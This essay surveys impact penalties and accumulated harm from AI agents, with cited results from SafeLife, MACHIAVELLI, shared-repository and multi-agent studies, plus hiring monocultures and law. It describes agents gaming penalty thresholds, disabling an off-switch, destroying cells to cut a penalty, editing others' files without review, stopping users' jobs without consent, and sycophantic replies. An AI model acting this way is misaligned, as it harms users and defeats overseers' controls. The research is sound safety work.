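A hypothetical agent sets fees for 100,000 customers and earns more when it charges more. Its developer subtracts a penalty for harm but ignores losses below 0.5 units per person, to avoid counting trivial ones. A unit is worth \$100, as before, so the agent can take \$49 from every customer, or 49,000 units in total, without any penalty.

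A human policymaker might end up just below the threshold by chance. An agent that maximises its reward will go there deliberately, because it is the most profitable place that costs nothing. Other penalties also make it cheaper to spread the same total loss across everyone:

| Penalty | 0.49 from each of 100,000 people | 100 from each of 490 people |
|---|---|---|
| Excess over 0.5 | 0 | 48,755 |
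| Largest loss | 0.49 | 100 |
| Sum of squares | 24,010 | 4,900,000 |
| Group gap for G | 0 | 0 |
| Total harm | 49,000 | 49,000 |

(The last column assumes that 49 of the 490 people belong to G, in proportion to its size.)

Naiff and Goel suggest a rule like the largest-loss penalty as a conservative way to combine people's views, in which an act counts as impactful if it is impactful to any human. This rule protects someone who is unusually vulnerable, but it gives no extra protection when many people each lose a little.

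Squaring still penalizes small losses, but only very lightly. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for each unit it takes and loses points equal to the square of each person's loss. Taking $h$ units from one person then earns it $h - h^2$ points, which is highest when $h$ is 0.5. So it takes 0.5 units from everyone, however many people there are. From 100,000 people, that is 50,000 units, slightly more than in the threshold example.

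An agent can spread harm over time as well as over people. If the threshold applied separately to each action, the agent could take 0.49 from everyone a hundred times, for a total of 4.9 million units. The threshold has to apply to each person's accumulated loss, as in Parfit's case of the harmless torturers.

Even a penalty without a threshold can miss damage if it is calculated only one step ahead. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. If one auxiliary goal is to stay on, disabling the switch at the first step has a penalty of only 1 before scaling, because the agent could still have disabled it at the second. If disabling the switch were compared with actually shutting down, the difference would be 250 at their default discount rate. They address this by simulating what would happen over several steps if the agent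 did nothing further.

### What happened when researchers tried penalties

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) tested an impact penalty in a grid world based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die according to simple rules. Agents earn points for creating or removing certain patterns. Some green patterns are fragile, while devices called spawners keep producing new yellow ones. The penalty added up all the cells that differed from their starting state, except the agent's own cell and its goals.

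These are the averages for the task of removing patterns on boards with spawners. Damage runs from 0 to 1, and yellow patterns score about 0.1 even if the agent leaves them alone:

| Penalty per changed cell | Task performance | Damage to green patterns | Damage to yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

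With a penalty of 0.5, damage to green patterns fell slightly, but damage to yellow ones rose about tenfold. The penalty counted every new yellow cell as a change from the starting state, even though the agent hadn't caused it, so the agent lowered its penalty by destroying yellow cells. With a penalty of 1.5, the agent protected both kinds by doing almost nothing.

The penalty failed mainly because of its baseline rather than because it summed effects. SafeLife's official safety score covers only green patterns, so a penalty of 0.5 appears to improve safety. The harm became visible because Wainwright and Eckersley also published a separate figure for yellow patterns. Alamdari and colleagues report that a later version of AUP, which used a neural network to compute a single auxiliary goal, did well at avoiding side effects in SafeLife.

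Attention has since moved to agents built on language models. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied these agents' unrequested side effects when evaluating models rather than when training them. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply the idea behind AUP while an agent is running. Instead of auxiliary goals, they use several overseers, which can be smaller models, to score each action the agent might take. The penalty for action $a$ is

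$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i |q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)|,$$

where $q_i$ is an overseer's score and $a_0$ is a cautious default action. Nobody has to choose a fixed weight for the penalty. The weight rises after a violation and falls after a safe action, which keeps the long-run violation rate near a target.

Overman and Bayati tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which people have labelled unethical actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five overseers based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 each watched for a different kind of problem, such as harm or dishonesty. In one of the two games, the results were:

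| Target violation rate | Actual violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |

The first reduction in violations was free, within the margin of error, but stricter targets cost the agent some reward.

Because the formula adds up the overseers' scores, five mild concerns can count as much as one serious one. That helps with harm that is slight in each of several respects. But the formula also penalises an action that every overseer considers better than the default, because it counts differences in both directions. The target is an average over time, and the games' labels count each violation equally, so a low violation rate could still include some very serious violations. Overman and Bayati say their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

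A study from October 2026 penalised harm to other people's work directly. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, gave two language-model agents separate tasks in a shared code repository. When the reviewer was unavailable, the agents often did each other favours by changing files without review. On the test tasks, the obvious change would break software belonging to an absent team, although a safe alternative always existed. Choudhury and colleagues compared a penalty for harmful favours with two kinds of automatic feedback about failures. With 200 tasks per condition, their percentages imply these counts:

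| Condition | Favours | Harmful favours | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 155 | 68 | 43.9% |
| Penalty for harm | 141 | 34 | 24.1% |
| Feedback listing the edited files | 165 | 42 | 25.5% |
| Feedback identifying the edit at fault | 174 | 36 | 20.7% |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours. Choudhury and colleagues point out that this was partly because the agents cooperated less, and the agents who needed help completed 70.5% of their tasks, down from 77.5%. But the number of safe favours rose from 87 to 107, so the agents must often have switched to the safe alternative instead of refusing to help.

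Which intervention looks best depends on whether harmful favours are measured as a share of all favours or as a count. Precise feedback led to the smallest share, but the penalty led to the smallest count because agents who faced it did fewer favours overall. The difference in count, 34 versus 36, is too small to mean much. Agents who received precise feedback did 31 more safe favours than those who faced the penalty, which makes feedback the more attractive option here.

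The study used one model for these comparisons and treated all the absent teams as one party. A favour counted as harmful if it made any of their tests fail, so breaking one team's service counted the same as breaking several.

### Charging for harm at several levels

The simplest remedy for harm that an agent spreads thinly is to penalize total harm, so that dividing it among more people doesn't reduce the penalty. But as the fee example shows, this also gives the agent no reason to avoid concentrating the same harm on a few people.

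An agent can avoid a penalty on the gap between groups by charging everyone equally. The penalty in Beckers and colleagues' collective utility model is also fixed, however large the gap becomes. A penalty that grows with each group's average loss avoids both problems.

A developer could combine the three levels by adding together:

- the total harm,
- the part of each person's loss above 0.5,
- for G and for everyone else, the part of the group's average loss above 0.05, multiplied by the number of people in the group.

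With equal weights, the penalties would be:

| Who bears the harm | Total | Personal excess | Group excess | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,000 | 0 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Q, random victims | 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Q, all victims in G | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| R | 1,000 | 995 | 0 | 1,995 |
| 0.49 from everyone | 49,000 | 0 | 44,000 | 93,000 |

The total term penalizes all harm, and the other two terms increase the penalty for harm that is severe for a person or falls heavily on a group. This seems better than using any single level, because an agent that stays just below one threshold is still penalized for all the harm it does.

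The weights are still a value judgement. P ties with the random version of Q only because the weights are equal, and doubling the weight on the group term would make P worse. If the weight on the total is high enough that harming people is never worthwhile, the other terms matter only when every useful action harms someone. This is still common, because most decisions about prices, routes or scarce appointments leave somebody worse off.

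A person-level penalty also requires the agent to estimate each person's loss. Lindner and colleagues, however, report advice that designers should avoid very detailed descriptions of the world because they make a penalty sensitive to irrelevant changes. In their example, an agent that forecasts online sales doesn't need to model every customer separately. Broad averages are not enough for a penalty that depends on how much each person loses, though they may be enough for a forecast.

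## Whether harm from many small sources needs its own measure

A penalty on one agent covers only the harm that agent does. Suppose 10,000 companies each run an agent that may do up to 10 units of harm in total. If each agent takes 0.0001 units (one cent) from each of the same 100,000 people, it stays within its limit. But together the agents take 100,000 units, which is \$100 from each person and a hundred times the total under policy P.

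Applying the threshold to each victim's total loss solved the problem in Parfit's torturers case. It would work here too, but only if someone could add up the harm all 10,000 companies did to each person, and each company normally knows only its own share.

### The joint impact of several agents

Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact even though no single one does. They also describe how to produce this effect on purpose. In their example, people want to use a laser to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. A single low-impact AI wouldn't help, because saving the planet is a large impact. So the designers build two AIs: Alice, which supplies the laser's x-coordinate, and Bob, which supplies the y-coordinate. Each is scored as if the other were switched off. In that case the laser would miss, so each AI's answer would change almost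 nothing and its penalty for impact is close to zero. Since both are in fact switched on, the laser hits the asteroid.

Two AIs can have an enormous joint effect even though their penalties add up to almost nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein want to use AIs this way, but the same kind of combination could also do damage.

To prevent unwanted combinations, they suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, so that it has no reason to plan around what another will do. They describe this as a patch for one problem and say there may be others. The patch seems weak, because the laser example relies on much the same indifference. It also doesn't prevent harm from accumulating, since the 10,000 fee-charging agents can ignore one another and still take \$100 from everyone. And the laser design fails if the two AIs can observe each other, because an AI built to act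 as if the other were off may behave unpredictably when it sees that the other is on. Agents that share a market or a code repository would see each other constantly.

Alexander Turner, who developed attainable utility preservation with colleagues, has suggested a stricter requirement, under which the joint impact of several interacting low-impact agents should not exceed the sum of their individual budgets. This would rule out the laser but still allow the 10,000 agents to take 100,000 units, which is the sum of their budgets. To keep the total at P's 1,000 units, a regulator would have to limit each agent to 0.1 units and lower that limit whenever another company launched an agent.

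### One agent for everyone or one agent each

A group of agents can also produce a bad result when most of them do nothing wrong. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a coordinator, a single AI agent that serves a whole group of users, with a team in which each user has their own agent. They wrote 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, tested up to five models, and usually ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement. In every setting the users share something scarce:

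- Between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget for AI computing that is too small for all their jobs.
- Four programmers want their fixes merged into shared software before a deadline, and there isn't time for all of them.
- Urgent patients contact a fully booked clinic, which has to move routine appointments to fit them in.
- Personal assistants arrange a group order or booking, and one user has made a specific request.

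These are the results for two Claude models in the first three settings, with teams whose agents could message each other:

| Setting and measure | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software fixes: value merged, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
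| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In the fourth setting, the coordinator honoured the user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

Inaction explains part of the gap. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. An idle agent would get a perfect score under an impact penalty. In the clinic, some patients' details arrived over several calls. In 80% of the cases where the Opus 5 team failed one of these patients, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end.

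The group's score can also hide harm to individual users. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a designer who looked only at the group's total would have a reason to encourage the interference.

Teams can outperform the coordinator. Paliskara and colleagues gave every agent in the clinic three instructions, including one not to pass urgent patients on to alternatives such as a waiting list. The Opus 5 team's success rate rose to 95.3%, above its coordinator's 84.3%. With the computing budget, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator when an extra agent directed the others and ranked jobs by value. Opus 5's clinic teams did worse when their agents could message each other (69.5% against 81.0%), so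 more communication didn't help by itself.

Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that AI systems individually aligned with human values can still form harmful collectives. The experiments support a modest version of this claim. Better instructions to each agent fixed much of the problem, but the researchers could see the need for them only because they had scored the outcome for the whole group.

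### When every firm rejects the same people

Nobody usually scores the whole group when separate firms screen job applicants. Suppose 10,000 suitable people each apply to the same ten firms, and each firm wrongly rejects 10% of them. The firms' errors may be independent of each other, or all ten firms may reject the same people because they use the same model:

| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
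|---|---|---|
| Each firm's error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Total wrongful rejections | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People whom no firm rejects | 3,487 | 9,000 |
| People whom one firm rejects | 3,874 | 0 |
| People whom all ten firms reject | 0.000001 | 1,000 |
| Sum of squared rejections per person | 19,000 | 100,000 |

Suppose ten firms each wrongly reject 10% of the same 10,000 applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten wrongly reject a given person is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. If their errors are identical, it is one in ten. The total and average number of wrongful rejections are the same in both cases, and no firm can tell the cases apart from its own records. Counting everyone who is wrongly rejected at least once even makes identical errors look better (1,000 people against 6,513), because it treats a person rejected by one firm, who still has nine other chances,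 the same as a person rejected by all ten.

The sum of squares reveals the difference if an analyst adds up each person's rejections across firms before squaring. If each firm instead squares the rejections on its own list, every victim on it counts as 1, and the combined score is 10,000 in both cases. The familiar person-level rules can therefore detect this harm without a new formula, as long as someone has records that link the firms.

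Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call the phenomenon outcome homogenisation. They measure it with a ratio:

$$\frac{\text{share of people whom every system fails}}{\text{share expected if the systems failed independently}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce. If ten firms each wrongly reject the same 10% of people, the ratio is a billion. Dividing by the expected share separates overlap from plain inaccuracy, but it also removes information about scale. At the same error rate, if only one person in a million were wrongly rejected by all ten firms, the ratio would still be 10,000. An auditor should therefore also report the share of people affected.

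### What researchers have measured

The first experiments used public datasets rather than real decisions. In the 2022 paper, Bommasani and colleagues found that models trained on the same data generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples. The overlap was larger for individuals than for racial groups, whose ratios were close to 1, so an audit comparing racial groups could have missed it. Adapting several systems from one shared model gave mixed results. In the image tests, failures overlapped more among systems trained from scratch than among those built on a shared model, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

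*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial products, including three companies' speech recognition systems. On one dataset, the systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. All three failed on 12.9% of recordings, compared with the 2.7% expected if their errors were independent. Improvements helped less than the error rates suggest. When one system got better, only 10% of its gains were on cases that the other two got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of those it could have improved on.

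Language models show the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. The paper also simulated firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if each firm had picked interviewees at random. The simulation used only 60 résumés and gave every firm the same job description, so some of the agreement between firms was probably justified.

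The best evidence so far comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses data from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants using online games. The data cover about 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The company's models recommended against 41.8% of applications on average, which usually leads to rejection. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If every position had rejected 41.8% of applicants independently, the figure would have been about 3%. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about 21 people, were recommended for none.

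One reason for the overlap is that pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days. A bad performance could therefore count against someone for most of a year. But when the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant. An applicant would need to apply to about 25 positions to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models were independent.

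For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US firms. The share of applicants rejected by every firm they applied to was close to what would be expected by chance. This suggests that a shared vendor makes a difference, but the comparison is imperfect because the experimenters had made the applicants about equally appealing, which gave employers less to agree about than they would have with real people.

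Post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, may increase the overlap between models' rejections. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten open language models choose between pairs of candidates. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually chose the rival. The exclusion rate was 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% after.

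Most of this increase came from closer agreement about qualifications, which may not be harmful. If all ten models always picked the better-qualified candidate, they would unanimously reject about half of the candidates. The difference by age is more troubling. When the researchers gave the same candidates different graduation dates, the exclusion rate after post-training was 20.1% for the older versions and 14.5% for the younger ones.

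### Whether exclusion everywhere is a separate wrong

If there are fewer jobs than applicants, some people must be rejected everywhere, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged in 2022. Kim and colleagues cite an argument by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg that shared algorithms can benefit applicants on average, because firms hire about as many people as before and applicants with several offers can choose the job they like best.

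Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman disagree. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), they hold that excluding the same people at scale is unfair even if overall accuracy is high.

Averages hide concentrated harm, which is a problem for the otherwise plausible argument about averages. Suppose 100 people are out of work every month. If they are different people each month, 1,200 people lose one month each over a year. If the same people are rejected every time, 100 people lose twelve months each. The total is 1,200 months in both cases, but few people would consider the second as good as the first.

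### Whether anyone can measure accumulating harm

A single system can also do harm gradually. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible, and a reviewer would find nothing wrong with it. But over many sessions, the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and keeps confirming them, until the user struggles to consider any others.

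Li and colleagues conclude that checking individual answers can't establish that a system is safe for sustained use. They want developers to monitor how users change over time. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that emotional harm can build up over weeks or months even when no single output is harmful.

One objection to such monitoring is that nobody could interpret the results, and Li and colleagues concede much of this. If a user becomes more isolated, using the assistant may be a cause of the isolation, a response to it, or both. Measuring how a user changes also requires choosing an outcome, a baseline and a length of time. Li and colleagues present their own example as an illustration and don't claim it is typical.

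The existing evidence leaves the amount of harm uncertain. Ifländer and colleagues cite an analysis in which chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of messages, but the users in that analysis had all had bad experiences. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether sycophancy caused those experiences. *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (Thomas and Bartolo, 2022) reports that the number of Americans receiving unemployment benefits fell by 40% in the three weeks after facial identification software was introduced. Some of those who lost benefits were presumably fraudsters, and nobody knows how many were entitled to the money.

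These problems are a good reason not to blame a company based on a trend, but monitoring can still be useful. A company could randomly assign users to two versions of its assistant, such as one with memory and one without, and compare how they fare months later. By the standard formula, about 157,000 users in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a hundredth of a standard deviation. Few outside researchers could run such a trial, but the largest AI companies easily have enough users.

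Even a trial this large would measure only an average effect, which can be zero when some users gain and others lose. It would also cover only one company's product. If someone uses several assistants, or sees harmful content on several platforms, no single company can measure the combined effect.

### How laws choose the unit

The single-incident rule in California's SB 53 leaves out harm from many small incidents. It suits the law's narrow purpose of preventing catastrophes, and it makes it fairly clear to developers what to look for.

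Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative systems if they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to a person or a group of persons. Recital 29, which explains the prohibition, mentions harm that accumulates over time. A recital helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create duties of its own. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and a single death is enough to qualify.

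But Article 5 assesses one AI system at a time. If ten firms each used a lawful screening system and all rejected the same person, none of them would breach that article, and SB 53 wouldn't apply either. Thomas and Bartolo cite the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, who sees a possible model in EU environmental law. It offers ways to show harm to society when individuals would struggle to prove that a particular release of pollution violated their rights.

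Adding up outcomes across sources can hide harm as well as reveal it. US employment guidelines treat a hiring process as suspect if a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most selected group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all the pymetrics data, the selection rate was 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 80% threshold. When Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and these positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. New York City's guidance on its hiring-algorithm law includes a sample calculation that seems to merge data from several employers, which could hide such results.

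A regulator would therefore need to compare groups within each position and also follow individuals from one employer to the next. US agencies can't follow individuals using the workforce reports that large employers file each year, because those reports contain only anonymous totals.
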